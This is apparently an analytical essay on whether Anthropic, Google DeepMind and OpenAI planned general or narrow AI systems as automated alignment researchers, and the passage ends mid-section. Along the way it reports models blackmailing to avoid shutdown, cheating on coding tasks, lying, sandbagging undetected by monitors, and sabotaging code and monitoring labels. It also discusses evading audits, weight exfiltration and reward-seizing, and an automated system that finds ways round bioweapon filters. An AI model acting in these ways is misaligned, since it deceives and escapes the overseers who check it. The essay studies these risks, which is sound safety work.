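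The bumpers are checks for misalignment. During fine-tuning, the developer repeatedly audits the model by several methods, such as inspecting its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a check finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the training and tries again. Once the warnings stop, it releases the model and keeps monitoring it. If the same failures keep coming back, the developer changes plan. Bowman gives Claude 3.7 as an early example. Partly trained versions cheated on coding tasks, and Anthropic reduced the problem by adjusting the fine-tuning, although the released model still took some shortcuts.

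The argument for working this way has three steps:

1. Understanding alignment well enough to be confident in a model could easily take many years.
2. Developers can't count on being able to wait that long. There is little regulation of frontier AI, the industry is competitive, and early AGI would be immensely valuable for safety research and for the world.
3. Developers should therefore expect to use these systems before they fully understand them, and should concentrate on catching and correcting misalignment.

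In a note, Bowman adds that delay has a downside even for someone who cares mainly about misalignment, because a developer that is slow to trust early AGI may miss the chance to use it to prepare for far more capable systems.

This is a reasonable case against waiting, especially for a single company that cannot make its competitors wait too. But the essay compares using a general system now with waiting for better theory, and Bowman does not discuss using a narrow system now. Competition and weak regulation explain why somebody will build general systems soon. They affect which system a company should use for alignment research only because a separate model would take computing power and staff away from the main one. The value of early AGI to the world is a reason to release it, but has little to do with which system should do the alignment research.

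Its value for safety research is more relevant, because it favours whichever capable system is ready first. For a company already building a general model, that will usually be the general model. A system that is narrow by training needs a separate pretraining run, so it would probably come later. A fine-tuned version of the general model, or the same model with fewer tools and no network access, could be ready almost as soon. The argument therefore counts mainly against narrowness by training.

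In another note, Bowman writes that models have to become very good at safety research, and that his preference rests on his expectation that ordinary commercial incentives will produce most of that ability. If progress instead came increasingly from "narrow domain-specific investment", he writes, getting good safety research out of the models could become as high a priority as anything else in the field. Pachocki's remark that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but had more urgent aims, suggests that such investment already matters to some degree. But one remark about one company doesn't show that general progress has stopped improving research ability.

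### How much the bumpers can bear

If developers can't wait, a great deal depends on the checks. Bowman thinks half a dozen good ones should be enough for early AGI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are six independent checks and that each misses a misaligned model half the time. A misaligned model then passes all six with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. What the developer needs to know, however, is how likely a model that has passed is to be misaligned:

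P(misaligned | passed) = *mq* / (*mq* + 1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model, and *q* is the chance that such a model passes every check. The formula assumes that aligned models always pass. If *m* is 50%, about 1.5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If *m* is 99%, about 61% are, and the developer needs about 39 attempts on average before any model passes.

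Bowman acknowledges that each pass through the loop selects slightly for models that evade the checks. How much this matters depends on how good and varied the checks are and on how common misalignment was to begin with. He thinks a developer could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times with excellent versions of all the checks, but that a handful of attempts could be too many with only two or three of them.

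The assumption of independence is also generous. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists findings for and against it. In March 2025 its researchers reported that models could deliberately underperform on machine-learning experiments and research decisions, undetected by simple prompted monitors. In January 2026 they reported that audits before release can catch an overt saboteur, presumably the easier kind to catch. In July 2026 they described cases of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code and falsifying the labels used in AI monitoring. That last finding complicates this plan because some of the bumpers rely on AI systems for monitoring.

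A narrow system would have to pass the same checks. A developer has reason to want both, because the checks make a misaligned model less likely to get through and narrowness limits the harm it could do if it does. Bowman's plan already includes safeguards outside the model, and limits on access would fit into it easily.

He acknowledges that aligning a human-level model could still be extremely slow and expensive. In that case, the plan would work only if competition and regulation allowed developers as much time as they needed.

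### "Whatever model we have"

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) from a document he had written for colleagues. He describes a classic plan in which researchers get as far as they can before they reach the hard problems, then use "whatever model we have at that point" as an automated alignment researcher. He calls this a very good plan that Anthropic should absolutely follow. Of all the Anthropic texts, this one comes closest to assuming that the automated researcher will be a general-purpose model, because the plan uses whatever model exists at the time.

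Hubinger has four reservations, and all of them are about why people must keep working on the hard problems themselves:

- Automation will probably be gradual, so the research may still need a lot of human work when the hard problems arrive.
- The automated researcher itself has to be aligned, which may require solving some of those problems first. OpenAI gave much the same warning in 2022.
- People who have not worked on the hard problems won't know what to build the automated researcher for, or how to judge its work.
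- A race between companies may leave too little time for the automated researcher to finish.

He doesn't discuss whether a different kind of model would ease any of these problems, but his account of where misalignment comes from gives a reason to consider it. At the start of 2024 he thought the likeliest source of catastrophe was heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward a model for gathering resources and power. He gave this kind of training a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem, and in 2025 he still considered it the most concerning. He worried much less about pretraining, lowering his estimate from 5–10% to 1–5%, because a model trained purely to predict should end up as a predictor rather than an agent.

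If Hubinger is right, a developer could make an automated alignment researcher safer by leaving long, world-influencing tasks out of its training, without removing any of its knowledge. But those tasks have a lot of economic value, as he points out, so a company will want to train its main model on them and would need a separate version for the researcher. Hubinger does not make this argument for a separate system, but it is better than any the companies make. Its weak point is that months-long research projects might teach a model some of the same habits.

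### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 publications treat automated research as already under way. In *When AI builds itself*, written for the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a general model that has taken over one step of AI development after another, and ask what happens if this continues. The researcher throughout is Claude, including in an experiment where Claude-based agents studied weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model on a weaker one's judgements. Favaro and Clark do not argue for Claude over some other kind of system.

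Favaro and Clark sketch three futures. Progress could stall. AI could do most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results, which they think is where things are heading. Or AI systems could build their own successors. Favaro and Clark are least certain about whether and how alignment would be solved in this third future. The models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed, and they might be wise enough to stop if they found none. Or today's rare misbehaviour could build up from one generation of models to the next until people lost control.

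In that future, the same line of models would develop AI, research alignment and need aligning itself, while people would mostly oversee and verify. An obvious precaution would be to give the alignment research to a separate, more limited system, so that a fault in the main models would not automatically affect that research. Favaro and Clark neither propose this nor argue against it.

They predict that systems capable of automated AI research will have skills that transfer to the rest of science. If so, a system that is good enough at AI research will tend to have broad capabilities, and it would be hard to train a narrow one. They offer no evidence for this prediction, and it does not apply to limits on access.

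In August, Anthropic said that automating alignment research in particular would let safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself. This is an argument for speed, so a narrow system would satisfy it if it were fast enough.

Favaro and Clark think an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one company pausing alone would mainly change who is in the lead. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Bowman had treated the pressure to move quickly as a fact to plan around, but by June 2026 Anthropic was also trying to change that pressure.

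Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) continues this effort with a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027. Anthropic publishes the Roadmap under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles catastrophic risks. According to the first Risk Report under that policy, the Roadmap contains Anthropic's goals and specific plans for safety measures, so a plan for an automated alignment researcher would fit there. As of 19 October 2026, the goals include no plan for such a system, general or narrow. The Roadmap describes automated research as a capability to prepare for. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

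The Roadmap does include automating some individual safety jobs. Anthropic wants a system that investigates misuse of its products with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyber attacks. It also plans to have AI search the records of its own development work for worrying behaviour by staff or models. A third system, already finished, looks for ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared it with the outsiders it pays to do the same. Across 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competition took weeks to months.

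This task is well defined, so it ought to suit a specialist model. The Roadmap does not specify what kind of model would do it, and Anthropic does not present the task as a step towards a narrow alignment researcher.

The Roadmap had no active goal for alignment itself in October. Anthropic had just retired its goal of upholding Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, while it considered which goals would be most effective. The old text, still available in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, includes a rule for automated researchers. Anthropic would audit any internal model that it used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" if the model was significantly more capable than earlier ones in that role. The company could, and usually would, allow temporary use before the audit was complete. In Bowman's plan, full internal use comes after the audits. Under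 the rule, Anthropic responded to the risk of autonomous research by checking the general model more often, without changing its design.

Plans on access changed more. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolation in the near future. The isolation is meant to keep out very well-resourced attackers, but it would also limit how much of the outside world an automated researcher could reach.

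Anthropic's researchers have studied ways to make a model narrower through training. The *Alignment Science Blog* lists work on filtering weapons information out of pretraining data (August 2025), on confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model (December 2025), and on knowledge modules that a developer can switch on or off (July 2026). Its short summaries describe these as ways to control dangerous or dual-use knowledge and do not connect them with automated alignment research.

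### Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's general strategy, which has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to build an aligned model, using robust training and amplified oversight, the company's name for scalable oversight. They then add monitoring and access control, which can limit the damage even if the model is misaligned. This second line can make a model narrow by access, and it applies to AGI systems generally.

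In a post of 2 April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), a method for making AI planning easier to follow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that plans ahead can learn to take an innocent-looking early step because it leads to a bigger reward later. MONA instead rewards each step immediately, according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. For example, if a research agent chose easy test questions on Monday to get an impressive score on Friday, Friday's score would not add to the reward for Monday's choice. The agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer can see why they are useful.

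Like Anthropic's process-oriented learning, MONA restricts what the model is rewarded for in training without restricting what it knows. It would be a natural safeguard for an automated alignment researcher, but Google DeepMind presents it as a method for language models in general.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the safety team's own account of its work, is more explicit about which models will do research. It explains why the team now spends more effort on aligning Gemini. The team used to avoid Gemini's current priorities because they consumed a lot of effort and seemed to be poor analogies for future risks. It now thinks today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will greatly accelerate AI research that progress on today's models will carry over. It also wants to be ready in case near-future Gemini models directly drive self-reinforcing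 AI research.

The AI researcher that Shah and Farquhar have in mind is a version of Gemini. They focus on Gemini because they think it may do AI research at the company, and they don't claim that a general model is best suited to it. If Gemini is going to do that research, it should be aligned, even if the company also builds a specialist model for alignment. They discuss AI research as a whole and do not say which system should research alignment.

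The AI assistance they do describe consists of tools for human researchers. Several alignment projects have already used agents that quickly report how a model's behaviour differs before and after a change in training. An auditing system called Gram tests whether models tend to sabotage their work, then tries to isolate the root cause. The amplified oversight team spends most of its time on debate.

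In one of its studies, people checking facts did much better when an AI gave them evidence, but adding the AI's reasoning and level of confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy. Longer explanations from an automated researcher would therefore not necessarily make its output easier to review.

Google DeepMind may have more in progress. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside listing, includes a safety engineering team that works on "automated alignment research". Shah and Farquhar's summary does not mention that team or set out a plan for an automated alignment researcher.

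Shah and Farquhar do not propose a specialised system for alignment, although Google DeepMind has built such systems for other fields. AlphaFold, its best-known scientific success, only predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof was built only to prove mathematical statements. Shah and Farquhar mention neither system and do not explain why they propose nothing similar. Their interest in Gemini explains why they want to align Gemini, but it is not a rejection of specialised systems. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic cites AlphaFold as an early example of AI speeding up another science but draws no lesson from it for safety research.

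### The two companies on the three tests

In this table, "silent" means that the text neither proposes nor rejects a narrow design for an automated alignment researcher.

| Text | Whose view | Mention | Argument | Action | Sense of "narrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Core views on AI safety*, 8 March 2023 | Anthropic | Silent | Only against using smaller models for research | None | None |
| *The Checklist*, 3 September 2024 | Bowman | Yes | Briefly, against: wide release and revenue | None | Access and task |
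| *Putting up Bumpers*, April 2025 | Bowman | Silent | Indirectly, against waiting | None | None |
| *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025 | Hubinger | Silent | Silent | None | None |
| *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | Anthropic | Silent | Silent | None | None |
| *A Summary of Recent Work*, July 2026 | Google DeepMind's safety team | Silent | Silent | Tools for human researchers only | None |
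| *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, 19 October 2026 | Anthropic | Silent | Silent | Isolated environments, for security | Access |

Anthropic passes the mention test, and barely passes the argument test, because of a few sentences by one employee. Those sentences are about an assistant that stays in-house, so they give no argument for or against a system trained to be narrow. None of the company's own statements in the table passes either test. Google DeepMind's summary passes none of the three tests.

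The difference between the companies may partly reflect the kinds of document they publish. Bowman was thinking aloud about everything an AI developer might need to do, so he could raise an option and then drop it. Shah and Farquhar were listing work their team had finished or begun, and that list would not have included a design the team had considered and turned down.

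## How Jan Leike explained the plan, and what critics answered

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team, according to a copy of his home page at Longterm Wiki. His essays and interviews explain the plan more fully than either company's official posts. Several of his reasons would support a limited system, but he expected to build on a general-purpose model.

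### A minimal viable product

Leike set out the idea on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 29 March 2022, five months before OpenAI's official post. He argued that people might never find a permanent solution to alignment by themselves but could build a "minimal viable product", meaning a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try more things at once. Researchers could ask it for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best.

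He also thought a generally capable system could do this job without being fully aligned. It might withhold some of what it knew and still be useful, as long as it sometimes gave people helpful information. He thought it would not need access to the real world or the open internet either. He suggested starting with a capable language model trained on alignment papers and discussions from the web. That sounds like a specialist model, but he did not say whether he meant a new model or extra training for an existing one.

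Leike conceded that a very similar design might speed up AI progress more than alignment, since empirical alignment researchers spend most of their hours on ordinary machine-learning work. He answered that other people would automate machine-learning research as soon as models were good enough, so his project would not change the overall pace.

In *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found this a strange reply to the worry that the tool might do more harm than good. The critic wrote that using such assistants for alignment would make sense if they already existed. But Leike could be optimistic about the result, the critic argued, only if he believed either that alignment reduces performance very little or that OpenAI would have a large lead and the discipline to hold back. In *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, a LessWrong discussion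 of a later essay by Leike, another reader asked why a safety team should work on automation if others would do it anyway.

Leike gave a further answer in July 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. He said that if automation helps alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment gains more because it is the smaller field. This depends on what "equally" means. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers. If automation makes everyone ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 1 to 10. If each field instead gets 1,000 automated colleagues, alignment grows elevenfold while capabilities research only doubles, and the ratio improves to about 1 to 1.8. So the argument requires a company to give alignment a share of computing power far larger than its share of the staff.

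Leike did expect automation to make that easier. A company could move processors to alignment whenever its methods fell short, which is simpler than asking colleagues to stop work that excites them. But it could move them back as easily. If someone could build a system that was good only at alignment research, that would prevent this.

### What "narrower" meant in practice

Leike came closest to describing such a system in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published on 5 December 2022. He wrote that the model could be "narrower" because it would not need to understand biology, physics or human society very well. It would have to exceed human ability in only a few fields. But he added that OpenAI would in practice probably fine-tune a language model that understood all those subjects, though it could apply "some targeted brain damage" as a precaution.

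Like the official August post, Leike's explanation rules out making the model narrow through training. It adds that he might remove some of the broad model's knowledge, which goes further than ordinary fine-tuning.

Leike said the system could also do without internet access, contact with large numbers of people, the ability to run arbitrary code, long-term goals and lasting memory. He thought each of these limits should make alignment noticeably easier than it would be for a general digital agent that "acts in the world like a CEO". He expected them to widen the margin of safety for a while, but not to contain a very smart system that tried to break out.

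Leike's reason for starting with a language model was partly historical. A few years earlier, the likeliest route to advanced AI seemed to be training agents from scratch in games and simulated worlds. Those agents would have learned to survive and to win, and developers would have had to teach them how people think and what people care about. Language models avoided both problems, for the reasons OpenAI had given in August. In 2023, in interview highlights from 80,000 Hours, he still called them very helpful for alignment.

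This is a strong argument against game-playing agents, but it has less force against a language model trained only on technical papers and code. Such a model would know little about human values, but it would have no more of a drive to win than any other language model. Leike did not compare it with a general-purpose model.

In the LessWrong discussion, one reader thought alignment was too broad a subject for a narrow system because it includes unsolved philosophical problems, such as which requests an AI should refuse and what it means to help someone whose goals are confused. The person who replied conceded that philosophy is often much harder to evaluate than technical work, but doubted that preventing the most serious misalignment would require solving many new philosophical problems. If few need solving, a narrow technical system could do more of the work.

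### A theorem prover

According to Leike, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and others close to it objected that good alignment research takes creative planning towards goals, and that any AI good enough at such planning would be too dangerous to run. Leike replied that a much weaker system could help. His clearest example of a limited system was a hypothetical theorem-proving engine, which would take a mathematical statement in a formal language and return a proof or a counterexample. He thought it would be fairly safe, and useful for any alignment research based on formal mathematics. It could also help find security holes in software.

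People can safely use the engine's proofs without trusting the engine, because a simple program can check them. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must be either an axiom (an agreed starting assumption) or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. One common rule is that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". The program compares each line with the rules. The check doesn't depend on why the theorem is true or how the engine found the proof, so the program can be short and simple enough for people to inspect thoroughly. If the engine's proof contains an error, whether accidental or deliberate, at least one line breaks the rules and the program rejects the proof.

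The checker confirms only the statement that people wrote down. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training method makes a model honest. The engine might prove that the method keeps some quantity below a limit, but the researchers would still have to work out whether that quantity has anything to do with honesty. They would also have to rely on the axioms, which, as Leike noted, nobody can prove to be free of contradictions.

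Most alignment research has no equivalent of a theorem prover, which can check a proof no matter who wrote it. One reader of the March 2022 post illustrated the danger with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, a promising proposal chosen at random would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working. Another participant answered that, by the same arithmetic, proposals written by people would almost never work either, so the real odds depend on how the author arrives at a proposal.

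For ordinary research, Leike relied on OpenAI's assumption that judging work is easier than producing it. His evidence was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the Superalignment plan at length in July 2023, thought 77% was terrible and that at least one decision in eight must be wrong. If two committees make errors independently with probability *e*, they disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a 23% disagreement rate implies an error rate of about 13%, close to his figure. Most authors also aren't trying to hide flaws from reviewers, whereas Leike himself warned that a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in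 training.

Mowshowitz agreed that the theorem prover would be useful and could be safe, and that people should probably build such narrow tools. But he objected that humans would still limit the pace of research, because they would have to do all the work that requires planning. A theorem prover also has no obvious place on a scale of human intelligence, and he did not think it was what OpenAI meant by a human-level alignment researcher.

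A participant in the LessWrong thread argued that Google Docs helps with alignment research, but nobody would call it a plan for solving alignment. A tool that makes researchers 20% more productive leaves the field short of talented people, whereas Leike wanted to turn computing power directly into research. The reply was that the dispute might depend on how much planning it takes to do 95% or 99% of the work. A theorem prover trained by reinforcement learning does plan, but only to complete the current proof. Much would depend on where developers end the stretch of work they reward.

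The engine is a good counterexample to the claim that every AI useful for alignment research is dangerous, but it is a poor model for the automated researcher, and Leike didn't offer it as one.

### Small tasks and a large goal

By the time he spoke to Filan, Leike had a more ambitious way to avoid long-term planning. People could give a system short, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiments after reading a new paper, writing the code for one of them, or describing the results. For each task, the system would only have to optimise the next few thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time. A general recipe would then join the tasks together, much as Auto-GPT, an early program for running language models in a loop, did.

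Filan thought this was in tension with Leike's aim of automating 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks, since a significant part of alignment research is deciding what an aligned AI would require. By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and people still do it, research can speed up at most 20 times. Automating 99.9% of the work would allow a speedup of up to 1,000 times.

Leike replied that the system could help choose directions too. People would put the broader goal in its instructions. During training, they would reward a suggestion as soon as it looked better than their own ideas, much as in Google DeepMind's MONA. They wouldn't wait four years to find out whether it had helped solve alignment.

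That answers Filan's objection but weakens the safeguard. A chain of short tasks can pursue a four-year goal even if no single task lasts more than a minute. The system is narrow by task only if each step is considered separately, and Leike estimated that people would do 1% of the work or less. He also thought it "very unclear" whether rewarding separate steps would keep up with rewarding the final result in the long run.

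### A researcher that nobody has to sell

Leike could tolerate this loss of performance because he wanted an automated alignment researcher that was very useful, easy to run in large numbers and aligned enough to trust, not the most capable one possible. He told Filan that a high alignment tax (the performance or money given up to make a system safer) can be fatal in the market, because customers will prefer a more capable chatbot. But an automated alignment researcher "doesn't have to compete in the market". It only has to be useful to the company that built it, and the alternative is to hire more people, which doesn't scale well. He had made the same argument in December 2022, adding that the total cost had to stay manageable.

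Leike's point that the automated researcher and the product don't have to be the same system weakens a purely commercial explanation for using general models. Sales explain why OpenAI builds general models, but not why its alignment team should do research with them. By Leike's reasoning, the team could use an automated researcher that would fail as a product. If the team could give up some capability by training on separate steps, it could also give some up by removing knowledge about weapons or persuasion, or by using a slower specialist. Bowman reached a different conclusion at Anthropic in 2024, partly because he expected the company to want to release its systems soon.

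Commerce still matters indirectly, because it has already paid for the general model, whereas the alignment budget would have to pay for a separate one. Alignment research also has to keep pace with AI progress, regardless of competition for customers. Leike thought it reasonably likely that AI would improve very fast once it could help to develop itself. Automated alignment researchers would then have to do thousands of years' worth of work every week to keep up. A limited system can be less capable than the company's best product, but it must be fast enough to finish the research on aligning the next model before that model arrives.

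### Who supplies the model

Leike told Filan that the plan needed both a system smart enough to do alignment research and a way to align it. He wasn't working on building the system, but he said many others were and would definitely succeed, perhaps just by training a much larger model. His own work began once he had a "really smart pre-trained model" and had to get it to do the research honestly.

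This division of labour is probably a large part of why no narrow design appeared. A model gets its breadth from pretraining, which Leike said other people at the company did, so his team could only work on finished models. Nearly all the limits in his December 2022 essay can be applied to a finished model: fine-tuning, removing some knowledge, cutting off the internet, and doing without memory.

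Leike's team tried "a whole bunch" to use GPT-4 for alignment research, but it was not smart enough to be very useful. Leike did not propose a specialist model instead. He said that if later models were not good enough either, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. The December essay does mention a plan to train research assistants on alignment researchers' preferences, using the method that had produced InstructGPT, which would have specialized a general model through fine-tuning.

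Leike also divided his team's research into ordinary machine-learning work, such as running experiments, and work particular to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight. He expected the wider AI field to automate the first kind, and saw his team's job as automating the second. That would leave his team with mostly fuzzy tasks, which give a developer the least to train a narrow system on, while others automated the work that suits such a system best.

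Since the team would receive a finished model, Leike proposed to measure its dangers. He wanted to compare how well it could lie consistently, or copy its own weights out of the company's control, with how much it could help with alignment. Knowledge of many facts didn't worry him. He called the order in which models acquire these skills an empirical question. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also in 2023, he said the aim was to align a system about as smart as the smartest people doing alignment research. He expected its abilities to be uneven, like those of GPT-4, which had a superb memory for facts but was poor at arithmetic. A general model might therefore be useful before it was dangerous, without being designed that way.

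Leike never gave the division of labour as a reason against narrow systems. It helps explain why they were absent, but it is a weaker justification, because he could have asked the colleagues who trained the models for a version trained on different data. Mowshowitz had a simpler explanation. He said alignment "isn't a narrow safe domain that can be isolated" because it draws on general skills and knowledge. If he is right, there was no suitable narrow model for the team to request. Mowshowitz's support for tools like the theorem prover suggests that his argument applies to the whole job more than to its parts.

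Relying on others for the model also means accepting how they trained it. Responding to Leike's plan that same July, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways to train an AI that proposes changes to research code, each with a drawback. In process-oriented learning, people judge a proposed change without running it. The AI gets no credit for knowledge they lack, so this method loses more performance as models improve. Alternatively, people can run the change and reward the AI for a better result. An AI trained this way may learn that the surest way to get a high score is to seize control of the computer that calculates it.

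Christiano thought that neither problem was large yet, and that AI might well produce a huge amount of research before the second became serious. He thought Leike leaned towards judging results, as an employer would, though he wasn't sure. To Filan, Leike sounded more favourable to judging each step. Leike's argument about the alignment tax supports judging each step, because a researcher that doesn't compete in the market can accept the lost performance. But whoever trains the model makes that choice, and a team that takes over a model already trained on outcomes can no longer make it fully.

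### What Leike kept and dropped by 2026

The models did go through a great deal of outcome-based training. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike recalled that early in 2025 the results had made him nervous enough to write an internal Anthropic memo about them. Claude 3.7 cheated, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of the time were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By the end of that year he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Audits by AI agents found far less misbehaviour in newer models, including those of OpenAI and Google. In Claude, some extra training data had cut "agentic misalignment", which covers behaviour like the blackmail, to almost nothing.

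If fixing a general model is this easy, there is less reason to build a limited one. But Leike cautioned that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what the models produced. Hubinger agreed, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that overseeing systems smarter than people was the crucial problem and remained untested. Leike's essay also came half a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

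Leike kept the modest goal of 2022. Developers still only had to align a model that was as good as they were at alignment research and more trustworthy, rather than align superintelligence directly. People would be able to follow the model's work because alignment research was their own field. But he no longer described the model as narrower, or discussed removing knowledge, cutting off the internet, limiting agency and memory, the theorem prover or the alignment tax. The team's practice already went beyond some of those limits. Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself and reading most of the records of other models' behaviour.

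In their place he gave a new reason. The automated alignment researcher would be "a bunch of incremental improvements to the existing models", so Anthropic could improve its safeguards gradually along with them. This is a fairly good argument for using a general-purpose model, because Anthropic has years of experience with how Claude goes wrong, and much of that might not carry over to a new kind of system. But the argument assumes gradual change, and Leike warned in the same essay that AI might soon improve much faster as it automates its own development.

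Leike had also changed his mind about which work mattered most. In 2023 his team's job was to automate the part of the work specific to alignment. By 2026 Anthropic had spent much of a year on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and he argued that automating all the engineering would be a great help even if people kept the decisions that need good taste, which took up only a very small part of the team's time. Those decisions would take up more of it as the engineering was automated, which is the same objection Filan had raised.

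The gains so far were much smaller than those Leike had discussed with Filan. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 people with the tools can match 100 without them, the tools make each person about a third more productive. If managers would give up only 10% of their staff, the gain is about 11%.

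For judgements that are hard to automate, Leike suggested training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try many things, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments. The first approach would again mean fine-tuning a general model to make it narrower.

A reader who commented on the essay thought this missed a structural problem. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, will tend to make the same mistakes. That is a reason to want at least one automated alignment researcher that was not developed from the company's main model, whether or not it is narrow. The reader also thought that fuzzy judgements are everywhere. A model that writes a program decides what to plot and which odd results to mention, so nobody can collect all the judgements in one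 place to check them. This counts against relying on narrow tasks, since even a short, well-defined job contains judgements that nobody specified.

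## Designs for limited research AI, and whether the developers took them up

By 2025 the companies could have drawn on at least three published designs for research systems more limited than a general agent. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed dividing research among many bounded services. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors proposed using a language model purely as a predictor. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio proposed a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals. All three allow the system broad knowledge but limit what it tries to do or how much of a project it handles at once, so none requires training the system to be narrow.

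### Predicting what researchers would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer could get alignment research from a pretrained model. To predict text well, a model has to capture a lot about the world behind it, including who writes such text and why. A developer can condition the model by giving it the opening of a document, and the continuation reflects the kind of world where that document would exist. For alignment research, the developer supplies an opening that good research would be likely to follow.

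They tried this on GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued with an essay saying that there is no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what an article with that title would contain. When they presented the title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an announcement of a full solution, followed by a generic introduction. The new opening had still changed the kind of author the model was predicting.

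A more ambitious prompt would be a page dated 2050 from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work. If a model could predict what that page would really say, people could read decades of research early. The models of the time apparently couldn't do this. One often classified news articles dated after 2022 as fake, even when it classified the same articles with earlier dates as real. Hubinger and colleagues suggested training on text in date order, or labelling each text with its date and web address.

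The model in this design would know as much as any other language model, but it would only predict, without choosing its early words to make later ones easier to predict. The design doesn't fit any of the four senses of "narrow". Hubinger and colleagues considered it the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model.

### When the predicted author is an AI

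The main danger they identify is that the model may predict the work of another AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Similarly, the better the alignment research a developer asks for, the more likely the model is to predict an AI author. If that author is a misaligned superintelligence, the developer gets the model's best guess at what such a system would write to manipulate its readers. This can happen even if the model is neither hostile nor very capable, just as a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence would be a bad source of advice.

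Suppose the model assigns probability *s* to there already being a malign superintelligence that would fake the requested document, and probability *h* to people producing the document themselves. The chance that the predicted author is the superintelligence is then about

*s* / (*s* + *h*)

If *s* is 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk is about 1% when the developer asks for a useful paper that people had a 1 in 100 chance of writing. The risk rises to about 99% when the developer asks for a complete solution to alignment next year, which people had a one in a million chance of producing.

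Hubinger and colleagues considered several remedies:

- *Describe a world with less AI.* The opening could mention a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. This makes future superintelligence less likely, but it can't rule out one that already exists and is faking the evidence.
- *Remove AI-written text from the training data.* The model might learn never to predict an AI author. But a superintelligence could get people to write what it wanted.
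- *Accept only proofs that a program can check.* This is the safeguard in Leike's theorem prover, and it has the same limit, because few of the outputs people want are proofs.
- *Split the research into many short predictions.* Each would cover a short period, which leaves less time for a superintelligence to appear. However, the developer can't safely feed one result into the next prediction, because a year of research that appears overnight is itself suspicious. The predictions have to run in parallel. If each independently has a probability *p* of an AI author, the developer can expect one after about 1/*p* attempts.

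"Conditioning Predictive Models" concluded that conditioning could produce at most what some conceivable group of people could have produced, and that anything beyond that would need another method. It also warned that a prediction can make itself come true. For example, a forecast that a share price will fall can cause people to sell. A model that took such effects into account might start choosing predictions for their influence.

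Competition is another problem. One company might choose its prompts carefully, but a rival with an equally good model could ask for the full solution, and trying a reckless prompt costs far less than training a model.

### A design that Anthropic's researchers knew

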